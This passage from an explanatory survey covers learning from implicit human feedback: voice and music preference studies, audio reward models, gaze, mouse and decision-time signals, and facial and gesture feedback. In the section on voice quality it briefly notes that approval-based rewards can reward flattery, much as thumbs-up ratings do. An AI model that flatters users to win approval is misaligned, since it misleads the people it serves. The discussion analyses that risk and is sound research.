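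In most voice assistants so far, one system transcribes the user's speech, a language model writes a reply, and a third system reads it aloud. Wu, Mazaré and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aligning Spoken Dialogue Models from User Interactions* that this design lets a developer do all the preference training on text. But it is slow, loses the user's emotion and assumes that people speak one at a time. Newer models take in and produce sound directly, and a full-duplex model can listen while it speaks.

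There is little research on preferences for sound. *Preference-Based Learning in Audio Applications* (Broukhim, Shen and colleagues, 2025) screened about 500 papers from a March 2025 search and found only 30 that trained on such preferences. One shortcut is to convert the answers in an existing text dataset to speech and reuse the preferences people gave for the written versions. This works only if people prefer the same answers when they hear them.

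### The same answers, read and heard

*Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) tested that assumption on 100 pairs of answers from PRISM, the dataset behind the example about South Africa's president. The speech program Kokoro read every answer in the same neutral voice. The 94 raters who passed an attention check had been randomly assigned to read or listen to the answers. They scored each answer in a pair from 1 to 100, then chose the better one or called a tie. About nine people in each group rated each pair.

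By average score, readers and listeners favoured the same answer in 53 of the 100 pairs, about what chance would give. Some of this disagreement must be noise, since two groups of readers wouldn't always agree either. The study's reliability figures imply that two groups with identical tastes would agree on roughly 78% of pairs, but this is probably too high, because the figures also reflect differences between answers to different questions, which may be easier to tell apart. Even so, a separate analysis of the individual ratings also found that the effect of listening varied from pair to pair by more than chance would explain.

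Agreement was higher when both groups had a clear favourite. It was lowest for the 40 prompts that made sense only with the previous turn, where the winner changed 68% of the time, compared with 35% for the rest. This may be partly because everyone read the earlier conversation as text, so listeners had to connect a spoken answer to a written exchange. When raters gave reasons, listeners used the words "user" and "help" more often, while readers used "detail" and "response" more often.

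Readers and listeners both gave longer answers higher scores, but the same increase in length added 4.9 points to readers' scores and 3.5 to listeners' (p = 0.045 for the difference). Listeners can't skim an answer or see how long it is. Both groups received the two answers one after the other, and the second scored 2.6 points higher on average. A developer can randomise the order so that this bias evens out across a dataset, but it still affects individual choices.

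When listeners declared a preference, their two scores also differed by less than readers' scores did, by 28 points on average compared with 42. A developer who turns scores into choices using a cut-off suited to text would therefore record many real audio preferences as ties.

To measure reliability, Broukhim and colleagues used the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that reflects differences between the answers themselves. If one rater has reliability r, the average of k raters has

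reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

| Raters per answer | Listening | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| About 9 | 0.81 | 0.74 |

By a common convention, 0.5 is moderate and 0.75 is good. The differences between listening and reading could be due to chance, so audio ratings are not clearly noisier than text ratings. Listeners took 136 seconds per pair on average, and readers took 79. At the study's rate of $12 an hour, nine ratings of one pair cost about $4.10 for audio and $2.40 for text. To save money, Broukhim and colleagues suggest having an AI model rate both answers first. When the model's two scores were far apart, people tended to agree with one another, so two raters were enough for those pairs, while other pairs needed three.

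The study's main limit is that language models wrote all the answers to be read, while someone designing a voice assistant would want shorter sentences and no lists. The study is good evidence against reusing text preferences for spoken copies of the same answers, but it doesn't show how much readers and listeners would disagree about answers written for speech. The choice of voice also affected the results. In a follow-up on 30 of the prompts, a more expressive voice closed about 61% of the gap between listeners and readers in how different two answers had to be before they picked a winner.

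### Scoring how human a voice sounds

In *GSRM* (Shen, Jayashankar and colleagues, 2026), Meta collected ratings of how speech sounds. The training data include 31,000 ratings of synthetic conversations that last about 49 seconds each. Raters scored the speech from 1 to 5 on expressiveness, how well the expression suited the context, intonation, pacing, the naturalness of breaths and fillers such as "uh", and overall human-likeness. They also noted mispronounced words.

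To measure how consistently people judged human-likeness, the team split each recording's raters into two random groups and found a correlation of 0.53 between the groups' average scores. A speech model trained to output scores directly had a correlation of only 0.22 with the human average. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that was then about a year old, did no better than chance even when given five rated examples.

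The team concluded that models were failing to pick up the relevant details of the sound, and built a reward model that has to describe them before it gives a score. They prepared its training data in three steps:

1. A program finds every vowel in the recording and measures its length, its pitch and loudness, how much these vary, and whether the pitch rises or falls. It converts each measurement into a category such as "low" or "very high".
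2. GPT-4o reads these measurements alongside the transcript and writes notes on the strengths and problems of each sentence.
3. GPT-4o then sees the human ratings and writes an explanation of how the notes support them.

A 7-billion-parameter model learns to produce the notes, the explanation and the scores from the recording alone. In one example, it noted an extremely high pitch on the word "think" and a flat "all" in "I'm all ears". It gave the recording 2 out of 5 for human-likeness, the same score the human raters gave.

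The explanations are somewhat suspect because GPT-4o had the answer when it wrote them. In the same example, the model gave every individual quality at least 3 out of 5 and reported no mispronunciation, then justified an overall score of 2. The sentence-by-sentence notes do seem to help, since leaving them out of training lowered the correlation with human ratings by about 0.08. Leaving out pitch lowered it by more than 0.12.

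On recordings like those in training, GSRM's correlation with the human average was 0.40, barely above the best rival's 0.38. Its lead was much larger on conversations from a different speech system, where it reached 0.47 and the other methods reached at most 0.28. Shen and colleagues describe this as approaching human consistency, and they treat the correlation of 0.53 between two halves of the raters as an upper bound. That figure is too low to be an upper bound, because each half contained only three or four people, while GSRM was compared with the average of all the raters. If raters' errors are independent, the reliability formula with k = 2 gives the full average a reliability of about 0.70, and a perfect judge would correlate with it at about 0.83, the square root of its reliability. By the same reasoning, GSRM's 0.40 is about what one additional human rater would achieve.

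A judge this noisy can still be useful for training, since random errors partly cancel over thousands of answers. The team used GSRM to train a full-duplex model on 9,200 spoken prompts. The model gave four answers to each, and the reward was the average of GSRM's scores for the qualities in the rubric and for simple, colloquial wording. When people compared the trained and original models on 50 new prompts, they found the trained model more natural on 41 and the original on 6, with 3 ties. The improvement is large even for so small a test, but the raters judged only tone, pacing, intonation and naturalness, so the result doesn't show whether the answers remained accurate.

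Reinforcement learning worked less well for training GSRM itself. When the team rewarded the model for scores close to the human ones, it learned to give nearly the same score to every recording, which is a safe guess when most ratings are close to the average.

In *REAL*, Song, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained a judge model that compares two recordings of the same Chinese text and links each observation to a moment in the audio. To produce the reports used for training, two AI models analyze the recordings separately, and a third prompts them to recheck the audio wherever they disagree. The team then discards any report whose verdict differs from the human choice. The team notes that this filter checks only the verdict, so a report can pass with false claims about the sound. They rely on the third model's questioning to catch such claims, but it may miss an error that both of the other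 models make.

| Judge | 400 pairs with obvious differences | 207 pairs with subtle differences |
|---|---|---|
| REAL | 84.4% | 65.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.8% | 67.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni | 79.8% | 67.6% |

The table shows how often each judge picked the recording that people preferred. The gap on the subtle pairs is only four or five pairs, so it could easily be chance. Still, specialised training gave no visible advantage on those pairs. Newer general models are clearly useful for choosing between recordings, though this may be easier than scoring a single one. Song and colleagues have not yet used their judge to train a speech generator with reinforcement learning.

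### Learning when to speak

A recording of a finished answer can't show whether the answer came at the right moment, so Wu and colleagues used live conversations between members of the public and Moshi, a full-duplex model from the French laboratory Kyutai. They transcribed each conversation, noting the time of every word, and then deleted the users' audio for privacy. A language model, Mistral Large 2, flagged replies that were wrong, unsafe or badly timed. Because language models can't always judge timing from a transcript, a program also checked the timestamps.

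Each flagged reply became the rejected half of a preference pair. If Moshi had interrupted, the preferred version was usually the same reply, delayed until the user had finished. If it had stayed silent for too long, the preferred version was an answer at the right time. If the content was poor, Mistral Large 2 wrote a better reply. A speech program then recreated the user's words with their original timing. The users never rated anything, so their feedback is implicit, and an AI judge interprets it.

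Training used a form of DPO, which could teach timing through text tokens alone. Alongside its audio, Moshi produces 12.5 text tokens per second, with padding tokens wherever it isn't saying a word. A reply that starts two seconds later therefore begins with 25 more padding tokens, and DPO can make those tokens more or less likely. Including the audio tokens in the loss made the model worse at answering questions.

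| Training pairs | Questions answered correctly | Safety score | Words before 1.6 seconds of padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.1% | 70.9% | 21 |
| Content only | 36.7% | 67.7% | 27 |
| Interruptions only | 37.2% | 70.1% | 26 |
| Silences only | 39.4% | 77.2% | 89 |
| Final mix | 39.2% | 77.8% | 51 |

Most of the gains came from training on pairs in which the preferred version speaks and the rejected one is silent, perhaps because a model that doesn't respond gets the question wrong. These pairs also taught Moshi to speak more in general, so it talked almost without stopping. The final mix contains far fewer of them, but the model still says more than twice as much between pauses as it did before training.

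In a human evaluation, the trained model did better in conversations of about 30 seconds. Results were mixed in longer conversations, probably because most pairs came from the first bad reply in a conversation. The model had been trained on timing, but the raters worked from transcripts, so they couldn't judge whether its timing sounded right.

Later work trains models on more aspects of timing. *Multi-Faceted Interactivity Alignment in Full-Duplex Speech Models* (Ohashi, Zeghidour and colleagues, 2026) applies reinforcement learning to Moshi as it generates new speech. Kyutai's description of the model, *moshika rl seamless*, lists separate rewards for handling pauses, taking turns, responding to interruptions and briefly signalling attention, as with "mm-hm". A language model supplies another reward to protect reply quality. *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems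 with Reinforcement Learning* instead combines AI-generated rewards for content, audio quality and consistent emotion.

Conversations among several people are harder, because the assistant also has to work out whether anyone is talking to it. *Duplex-MPE* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open speech systems in this setting, including Kyutai's new model. MiniCPM-o 4.5 scored highest on three of the abilities tested. Some of the others spoke often but answered inaccurately or failed to stay quiet when they should have.

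### Choosing between pieces of music

A request for music often has no single correct answer. "Upbeat workout music" could mean a guitar solo or techno. In *MusicRL*, Cideron, Girgin and colleagues (2024) describe the first large attempt to train a music generator on human preferences. Google released its MusicLM model to the public, and the model produced two 20-second clips for each prompt. Users could award a trophy to the clip they preferred, with no instructions on what to listen for. The team kept 300,000 choices from users who had played both clips.

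A reward model trained on these choices predicted new ones only 60% of the time. The researchers did no better when they listened to 156 of the pairs themselves. Listeners chose the clip that an automatic measure rated closer to the prompt 51.6% of the time, and the clip with the better predicted sound quality 53.3% of the time. Listeners were therefore responding mostly to something else, which Cideron and colleagues call musicality.

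Even this weak signal improved the music. The table shows how often experienced listeners preferred each trained version to the original MusicLM, leaving out ties.

| Reward | Comparisons won |
|---|---|
| Users' choices | 74% |
| Automatic scores for matching the prompt and sound quality | 83% |
| Automatic scores, then users' choices | 87% |

The automatic scores did well on their own, perhaps partly because the listeners, unlike the users, were asked to consider the prompt and the sound quality. The reward from users was also easier to over-optimise. Training on it became harmful after fewer than 2,000 steps, whereas the automatic scores took about 10,000 steps to optimise. More raters per clip would make the average choice more reliable but wouldn't help someone whose taste differs from the average. Nearly two years later, *Aligning Generative Music AI with Human Preferences* (2025) still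 described this private collection as the largest known dataset of its kind.

People can also judge a model's description of a sound. In *Aligning Audio Captions with Human Preferences*, Hegde, Mahfuz and colleagues (2025) had listeners choose between two captions for a clip, then trained a small captioning model on a reward fitted to those choices. People preferred the trained model's captions 48% of the time on ordinary clips from a public dataset, so training had not helped there. They preferred them 54% of the time on clips that the original model described badly, and 59% of the time on similarly difficult clips from internal company data. Training also made the captions longer, because longer captions received more reward, until the team added a length penalty.

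### Voice quality and trust

Some evidence suggests that a better voice makes people think more highly of an answer's content. In Broukhim and colleagues' study, listeners scored each answer's content and sound quality separately. When they rated the sound one standard deviation higher, they also gave the content 7.8 more points out of 100. Listeners also scored the content 7.3 points higher on average than the original PRISM users, who had read the answers in their own conversations. The new readers' scores were within half a point of the original users' scores.

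Neither result proves that the voice caused the higher scores. People who like an answer may also rate its sound more highly, and the original users differed from the new raters in other ways. The scores also measure approval rather than trust, since someone can enjoy listening to an answer without believing it. The follow-up varied the voice and kept the words the same, as a test of trust should, but it also measured preferences.

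The speech-training experiments don't test whether a pleasant voice raises people's opinion of the content. Meta asked raters which voice seemed more human, but not whether they believed what it said. If a pleasant voice does have this effect, a reward fitted to overall approval will partly reward the voice, much as thumbs-up ratings can reward flattery. Separate scores for sound and content would at least let a developer see which had improved.

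## Gaze, mouse movement and decision time

While people compare two written answers, a developer can record which words they look at or skip, whether their mouse follows the text, and how long they take to decide. This requires no extra effort from them, but the data are hard to interpret. Someone may look at a sentence for a long time because it is interesting, because it is badly written or because their mind has wandered.

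### Predicted gaze

Eye trackers record fixations, the short pauses in which the eyes take in text. The equipment is expensive, and most preference datasets contain no gaze data. Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing Eye to AI*, therefore used models that predict how people would read a text. Their method, GazeReward, works as follows:

1. A prediction model, trained on recordings of people reading English, takes a prompt and an answer. For each token it estimates up to five measures, such as the length of the first fixation and the total reading time.
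2. A small network converts these measures into vectors of the size that the reward model uses to represent tokens.
3. The reward model receives the gaze vectors either as a separate block in front of the text or added to the vectors of the matching tokens.
4. The reward model trains on people's choices with the usual Bradley–Terry loss, while the gaze predictor stays fixed.

The table shows how often the reward model picked the answer that people preferred in two public datasets, OASST1 and HelpSteer2. The figures with gaze are for the best variant in each case.

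| Base model | OASST1, text only | OASST1, with gaze | HelpSteer2, text only | HelpSteer2, with gaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 65.5% | 71.5% | 53.3% | 62.4% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 65.9% | 70.2% | 54.7% | 62.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 66.3% | 71.0% | 54.1% | 58.7% |

Picking the best variant inflates the gains a little, but every variant beat the text-only model. The test sets were small (416 and 364 pairs), so a gain of five points is about 20 pairs. On RewardBench, a broader test of reward models, Mistral's score rose from 41.2% to 60.5%. Guessing would score about 50%, so that improvement is less impressive than it looks.

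The prediction model computes gaze from the same text that the reward model sees, so its predictions contain no information about any actual reader and are identical for two people who disagree about an answer. Any benefit must come from general knowledge about reading, such as which words slow people down, or from the extra inputs and the network that processes them. Training with shuffled gaze values would help distinguish these explanations. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues did not use their reward model to train a language model, so it is unknown whether the higher accuracy leads to better answers.

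Readers can see about 3 or 4 letters to the left of the word they are looking at and 14 or 15 to the right. To account for this, a follow-up paper, *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), spreads each token's predicted reading time over its neighbours, with the distance in each direction learned during training. This raised the accuracy of Llama 3 8B on OASST1 from 69.2% to 74.8% when the gaze vectors formed a separate block, and from 69.3% to 71.2% when they were added to the text.

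In the more accurate version, reading time spread much further to the right than to the left, as it should for English. A token three places to the right of the fixated token got 69% of the fixated token's weight, and one three places to the left got 0.1%. These figures use the average spread over six training runs, and the rightward spread varied widely between runs, so the resemblance to human reading is only suggestive.

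### Real readers in a laboratory

In *OASST-ETC Dataset* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025), 24 people read pairs of answers from OASST1 while an eye tracker recorded their gaze 60 times a second. Each person judged the answers to 30 prompts. A program matched every fixation to the nearest word, correcting for recorded positions that tended to drift up or down a line.

People spent longer on each word of the rejected answers, paused on it more often and made a longer first pause, but the differences were only 0.17 to 0.20 standard deviations. If the differences follow a bell curve, always guessing that the more slowly read answer was the rejected one would be right about 58% of the time. For answers on which all three readers agreed, the difference in reading time was 0.26 standard deviations, and the same guess would be right about 60% of the time.

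The labels "preferred" and "rejected" came from the original OASST1 raters, so the study compared its participants' reading with other people's choices. Reading may be more closely related to the reader's own choice. Answer length is a possible confound, because the preferred answers were longer and people may skim a long answer, which lowers the average time per word. Word length can't explain the result, since the preferred answers had slightly longer words, which normally take more time to read.

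The researchers repeated the analysis with predicted gaze from one of the two gaze-prediction models used in GazeReward. The difference in reading time shrank from 0.20 to 0.12 standard deviations, and for the unanimous answers none of the three measures differed significantly. The model therefore captured only part of how people respond to better and worse answers, which makes it harder to attribute GazeReward's gains to those responses.

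### Webcams and mouse paths

Most people read chatbot answers on a computer with no eye tracker. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) tested webcam and mouse data as sources of feedback. Their dataset, IFLLM, came from 59 crowdworkers who chose a topic from Wikipedia and asked chatbots at least three questions about it. In one part of the study, the workers saw two answers side by side and marked the better one, which gave 695 usable pairs. About ten times a second, the website recorded the mouse position and used the webcam to estimate which character the person was looking at.

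The team summarised these paths as features, such as how long the gaze or mouse stayed on each answer and how far into the answer it got. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, predicted the worker's choice from these features. The team used each set of predictions as preference labels to train eight small language models with DPO. GPT-4.1 mini scored the models' answers from 1 to 10 before and after training.

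| Source of the preference labels | Accuracy | Gain in score after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 55.5% | 0.12 |
| Gaze | 60.9% | 0.11 |
| Mouse | 62.7% | 0.35 |
| Gaze and mouse | 64.2% | 0.19 |
| The workers' actual choices | – | 0.11 |

The text alone was a weak predictor of the workers' choices because all the answers came from capable models. When asked to pick the better answer without training on those choices, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right only 53% of the time.

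The 64% estimate is too high, however, because the test pairs influenced the choice of features. Chang and colleagues chose the 50 most useful features using all 695 pairs, then measured accuracy by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on four-fifths of the pairs and tests on the rest. Without that selection step, the forest was right 60.7% of the time, so its advantage over text was about five points (36 of the 695 pairs) instead of nine. The results for gaze alone and mouse alone have the same problem.

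Some features also covered the time when workers were marking their preference. If the mouse tended to rest near the answer they were about to choose, the forest may have detected the act of choosing, which users don't do in an ordinary chat.

People tended to prefer the answer they had read further into, and to spend more time on it. This and the laboratory finding that people read rejected answers more slowly can both be true, because the laboratory study measured time per word. A reader can go slowly through the start of a bad answer and then give up, spending more time on each word they read but less on the answer as a whole. Developers will therefore misread some of the data if they assume that longer looking always means approval or always means difficulty.

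Mouse data was most informative for long answers, because workers had to move the mouse into an answer's text box to scroll. For short answers, mouse movement and gaze were only weakly correlated, and the forest relied more on gaze. The usefulness of mouse data therefore depends on the interface, and it might be much less informative on a page where both answers scroll together.

The DPO results are puzzling. Each gain has a standard error of about 0.05, so the mouse-only version clearly beat text, but the version with both signals did not. Yet the mouse-only predictions were less accurate than the combined ones. Stranger still, the workers' actual choices, which the forest was meant to predict, produced one of the smallest gains.

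Chang and colleagues suggest that noise in the gaze data hurt training on long answers. They also point out that the predictions, unlike the actual choices, came with confidence levels that their version of DPO could use. Both explanations are plausible, but GPT-4.1 mini may also score answers by different criteria from the workers, in which case a higher score doesn't show that the models suited their users better.

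The human evaluation was too small to settle this. It used 30 prompts and one 3-billion-parameter model, and two workers rated each answer. They scored the model trained on both signals 0.38 points higher than the same model before DPO, but they did not rate the mouse-only version, which had done best. The paper's figure for the model trained on text-based predictions is −0.05 in one table and −0.41 in another.

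The forest also needs the reader's behaviour as an input, so it can't score an answer until a real user has read it. GazeReward avoids this by predicting gaze from the text, but it loses information about the individual reader.

### Why quick choices suggest strong preferences

The time a person takes to choose is easier to record than gaze or mouse movement. People usually decide quickly when they strongly prefer one option and slowly when they like both about equally. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an online shop whose customers skip most products. Every skip is the same choice, but a customer who skips a product instantly probably dislikes it more than one who hesitates.

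The drift-diffusion model from psychology describes this relationship. Someone comparing A and B gathers evidence, and a running total of that evidence starts at 0. The total drifts towards A at a steady rate v, the difference in reward between the two options, while random noise pushes it up and down. The person chooses A when the total reaches +1/2 and B when it reaches −1/2. These boundaries, used by Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, give

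P(A chosen) = 1 / (1 + e^−v)

mean time = tanh(v/2) / (2v)

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. When v is 0, the mean time is 1/4. The units of time are arbitrary. The formula for the choice is the Bradley–Terry model again, so the diffusion model keeps the usual account of choices and adds a prediction about time.

| Strength of preference (v) | A chosen | Mean time |
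|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.231 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.190 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.121 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.083 |

Choices hardly distinguish a strength of 4 from one of 6, but the mean decision time is almost a third shorter at 6. Suppose a person makes the same comparison 25 times. The probability that they choose A every time is 64% at a strength of 4 and 94% at 6, so 25 identical choices are weak evidence of which strength is right. The average of the 25 decision times would fall on the correct side of 0.1 (above it for 4, below it for 6) with a probability of roughly 90% or more. A single decision time is much weaker evidence, because its standard deviation at a strength of 4 is 0.08, two-thirds of the mean.

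Choices and times combine into a simple estimate. If a choice of A counts as +1 and a choice of B as −1, then

v = average choice / (2 × average time)

At a strength of 6, the average choice is 0.995 and the average time is 0.083, which gives an estimated strength of 6.0. A developer rarely has 25 judgments of the same pair, so a reward model has to pool judgments across many pairs.

Sun and colleagues tested whether response times help a model adapt to a new kind of person. Their data came from 42 people who chose between pairs of foods, knowing they would receive a random item from the pair they chose. GPT-2, a small language model, saw 16 choices from people unlike those in its training data and predicted another choice. Its accuracy was 63.1% without response times and 70.5% with them. For people like those in the training data, response times raised accuracy from 67.5% to 71.0%. The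 choices and response times were real, but judging foods one has already rated is much simpler than reading two chatbot answers.

### Using times without trusting them too much

Li and colleagues applied the ratio of choices to times to a bandit problem, in which a system must decide what to ask next and find a person's favourite option within a time budget. Their method calculates the ratio for each comparison and uses linear regression to relate it to the options' features. In simulations based on three datasets of real choices and times, it identified the favourite more reliably than the same method without times. But the simulated people followed diffusion models fitted to the real participants, so the tests don't show how well the method works for people who behave differently.

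The ratio is sensitive to mistakes about time. If a model predicts a mean time that is 20% too short, the estimated strength comes out 25% too high. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, designed a loss that largely cancels this error. With the boundaries used above, it is

loss = average of (choice − 2 × v × t̂ − 2 × ṽ × (T − t̂))²

where T is the measured time, t̂ is the predicted mean time and ṽ is a rough estimate of the strength, which can come from choices alone. The last term corrects for the gap between measured and predicted times.

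Suppose the true strength is 4, the predicted mean time is 20% too short and the rough estimate is 3.6. The simple ratio gives 5.0, while minimising the corrected loss gives 4.1. The corrected result is off by only 2.5%, although the inputs are off by 20% and 10%, because the two errors multiply.

The paper's formulas also show how far response times could reduce the number of choices a developer needs. Suppose the same comparison is repeated many times and people choose A 73% of the time. Without response times, a developer would need about 1.2 times as many choices to estimate v equally well. The ratio rises to 1.8 when people choose A 88% of the time, 6.8 at 98.2% and 34 at 99.8%. Response times therefore help most when choices are lopsided. Developers often want to compare two good answers, and when these are close, the reduction is modest even if the diffusion model is exactly right.

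Sawarni and colleagues tested the loss on artificial data and on images from Pick-a-Pic, and it recovered the rewards more accurately than training on choices alone. But the image experiment used an existing reward model, PickScore, as the true reward and simulated both the choices and the response times, so it doesn't show that real people's response times contain the information.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) assumes less about decision time. It uses only the order of the times, and only within groups where they can be fairly compared, such as one annotator's judgments. Training ranks the comparisons in each group from fastest to slowest, with a fixed score of 0 at the bottom, and adjusts the reward model to make this ranking probable.

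Suppose an annotator makes one choice in 5 seconds and another in 20. The reward model puts the preferred answer ahead by 2 in the quick comparison and by 1 in the slow one. The probability of the ranking is

e² / (e² + e¹ + 1) × e¹ / (e¹ + 1) = 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.49

If the gaps were swapped, the probability would be 0.22. The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss would be the same in both cases, because it ignores which choice was quicker. When a group has only one comparison, the method reduces to Bradley–Terry, so a developer can mix data with and without decision times.

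On artificial data with simulated times, *ResponseRank* matched ordinary training while using 61% to 83% as much data. The researchers then tested the method on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared chatbot answers. This was the only one of these decision-time studies to use real response times for language, and the times did not help. Ranking comparisons by how many of their four annotators agreed raised the score on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 percentage points. The method can therefore benefit from a good measure of preference strength, but the recorded times were not a good measure of it.

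### What else takes time

Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the MultiPref times failed because they included not only the decision but also the time annotators spent rating the strength of their preference, judging separate qualities and justifying their answers. Even with a simpler form, annotators may spend most of the time reading. In CH-Wang and colleagues' study of long answers, a single choice took about seven minutes.

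Reading time can reverse the order of the estimated strengths. In the earlier example, preferences with strengths of 4 and 6 had decision times of 0.121 and 0.083. If the weaker preference is between two short answers that take 0.05 to read, and the stronger one is between two long answers that take 0.15, the total times are 0.171 and 0.233. A developer who put these totals into the formula would estimate strengths of 2.8 and 2.1, and conclude that the person cared more about the choice between the short answers.

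In Li and colleagues' simulations, using the whole response time in place of the decision time made little difference. But they assumed each person spent the same time taking in every question. That is reasonable for pictures of snacks but not for texts of different lengths. A developer could compare only texts of similar length, or subtract an estimate of reading time. But when reading takes minutes and the decision takes seconds, even a small error in the estimate could hide differences in decision time.

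People also differ in speed and caution. In the diffusion model, a cautious person has boundaries that are further apart, so they decide more slowly but more consistently. A slow choice from that person may reflect a stronger preference than a quick choice from someone careless, which is why *ResponseRank* compares times within one annotator. That comparison doesn't correct for the same person getting tired or being interrupted. Li and colleagues note that crowdworkers' attention varies and propose using eye-tracking to filter out unreliable times. That might work, but collecting decision times would then require a camera as well as a clock.

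### The cost in privacy

Gaze and mouse paths can reveal things a person chose not to type. If someone asks about a list of symptoms and their gaze or cursor keeps returning to one of them, the recording may expose a worry about their health. People choose whether to press a thumbs-up button, but they have much less control over where their eyes go.

Chang and colleagues obtained workers' consent, did not record video and removed worker identifiers before releasing the data. They acknowledge that their results might encourage companies to track mouse or eye movements without permission. The risk is more immediate for mouse movements, because a website can track them invisibly, whereas a browser normally asks before turning on a camera. The dispute over Meta's recordings of its staff showed that people can object strongly to such tracking even when they know about it.

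A company could reduce the risk by calculating a few summaries on the user's device, such as how far the person read, and deleting the full path. The random forest in IFLLM used summaries of this kind. The summaries would still be personal data if the company linked them to the question and the user's account. Predicting gaze avoids recording users, although someone must still record volunteers to train the predictor.

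So far there is little reason to track chatbot users' gaze with a camera. In IFLLM, adding gaze to mouse data raised accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points, and the language models trained with both signals improved less than those trained with mouse data alone.

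## Learning from gestures, facial expressions and brain signals

People nod, frown and point when they interact with machines, and electrodes on the scalp can detect the brain's response to a mistake before the person says anything. Most attempts to train machines on these signals have used game-playing programs and robots. Language models appear in recent work on pointing, in two systems that read users' faces, and in two 2026 studies of brain signals. Very little published work uses a smile, a nod or a brain response as the reward for training a language model, so most of the evidence is indirect.

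### From a reaction to a reward

The usual process has four steps:

1. A sensor, such as a camera, records the person.
2. A classifier labels the recording "good" or "bad".
3. A program assigns the label to one of the machine's recent actions.
4. Reinforcement learning treats the label as a reward of +1 or −1.

Classifier mistakes shrink the difference in average reward between good and bad actions. Suppose approval earns +1, disapproval earns −1, and the classifier is right 70% of the time. A good action then earns 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4 on average, and a bad one earns −0.4. The difference is 0.8 instead of 2, or 40% of its true size. In general, if the classifier recognises approval with probability a and disapproval with probability b, the difference is a + b − 1 times its true size.

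Even when some labels are wrong, the good action still receives more reward on average, so extra data can make up for the noise. If each label is right 70% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority of nine labels is right about 90% of the time. But more data won't correct a consistent error, such as reading a frown as disapproval when the person always frowns while concentrating.

Delay causes a different error, in which the program attributes a reaction to the wrong action. If a robot takes a wrong turn and immediately corrects it, but the person's frown arrives during the correction, the program penalises the correction. In *DQN-TAMER*, Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018) simulated people who reacted at once 30% of the time, one step late 60% of the time and two steps late 10% of the time. A program that always attributes the reaction to the latest action would be right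 only 30% of the time. If good and bad actions come in random order, the other 70% of labels carry no information about the actions they are assigned to, and the difference in average reward between good and bad actions shrinks to 30% of its full size. Combined with the errors of the 70%-accurate classifier, it shrinks to 12%.

In a simulated maze, adding human feedback directly to the ordinary reward sped up learning when the feedback came without delay. When the feedback was delayed, this method did about as well as using no human feedback. The researchers' own method treats the last three actions as equally likely causes of a reaction. It also learns to predict human approval and the ordinary reward separately, and gradually reduces the weight on approval, so the program can keep improving after the person has left.

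### Reading faces

Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, ran the largest of these studies, with 561 visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam. The visitors, aged 6 to 72, spent up to 15 minutes training a program to play a version of Super Mario by pressing keys to mark its moves as good or bad. The program used a method called TAMER, which learns to predict a person's approval and picks the action with the highest predicted approval. People who train programs this way press keys often at first and rarely later, so the researchers wanted to know whether facial expressions could replace the missing feedback.

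A camera filmed each visitor. The researchers told some visitors that their expressions would also train the program, although only the keys did. Some visitors also saw a leaderboard with the scores of family or friends who were training their own programs in the same room. Afterwards, the researchers trained a neural network to predict from two seconds of video whether the visitor had pressed the good or the bad key. The last column of the table applies the formula above to the network's accuracy on each kind of press.

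| Condition | Correct guesses | Share of the reward difference left |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 66% | 31% |
| Told that faces count | 70% | 38% |
| Leaderboard | 73% | 45% |
| Both | 78% | 54% |

Visitors moved their faces more when they believed their expressions counted, probably because they exaggerated. The classifier therefore worked best when the expressions were partly deliberate, more like a button press than a spontaneous reaction.

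Li and colleagues tested learning from visitors' faces only in a later simulation, in which the network's predictions replaced the recorded key presses. In the first three conditions, the program did only a little better than with random feedback. In the last, its game score reached about 10, compared with about 20 for error-free good and bad labels. The simulation still used the key presses to decide when to analyze a face, whereas a live system would have to determine which expressions were reactions to the game.

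Arakawa and colleagues trained a small robot car live in a physical maze. Their program counted a happy face as +1 and an angry, contemptuous, disgusted, fearful or sad one as −1. It misread about 15% of expressions. If every error flipped the sign of the reward, the average difference between the rewards for happy and unhappy faces would fall to 70% of its full size. They report that the car learned its way through the maze, but this was a demonstration without a measured comparison.

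Two recent systems give facial information to a language model while it is answering. *Facial-Expression-Aware Prompting for Empathetic LLM Tutoring* (2026) adds either a description of the student's facial movements or the most expressive video frame to the tutor's prompt. This made replies more responsive to the student's expression without retraining. But the students were simulations with faces from a video collection, so the test couldn't measure learning. *Aura* (2026) uses a webcam to choose how a language model should respond, then switches small add-ons to the model on or off to match. In a study with real users, it shortened conversations and produced larger learning gains than GPT-4o or Llama 3. The paper cautions that expressions vary between cultures and may not reflect what a person feels or thinks. Some users found it "weird" when the system stepped in unasked.

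### Pointing is usually an instruction

People can use gestures to tell a machine what to do or how well it has done. The robot experiment in *Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions* (2019) used both kinds. A nod gave the robot a positive reward and a shake of the head a negative one, while nine hand gestures stood for the nine actions it could take. Only the nods and shakes were judgments. The hand gestures were instructions, as is a request made to a machine in sign language.

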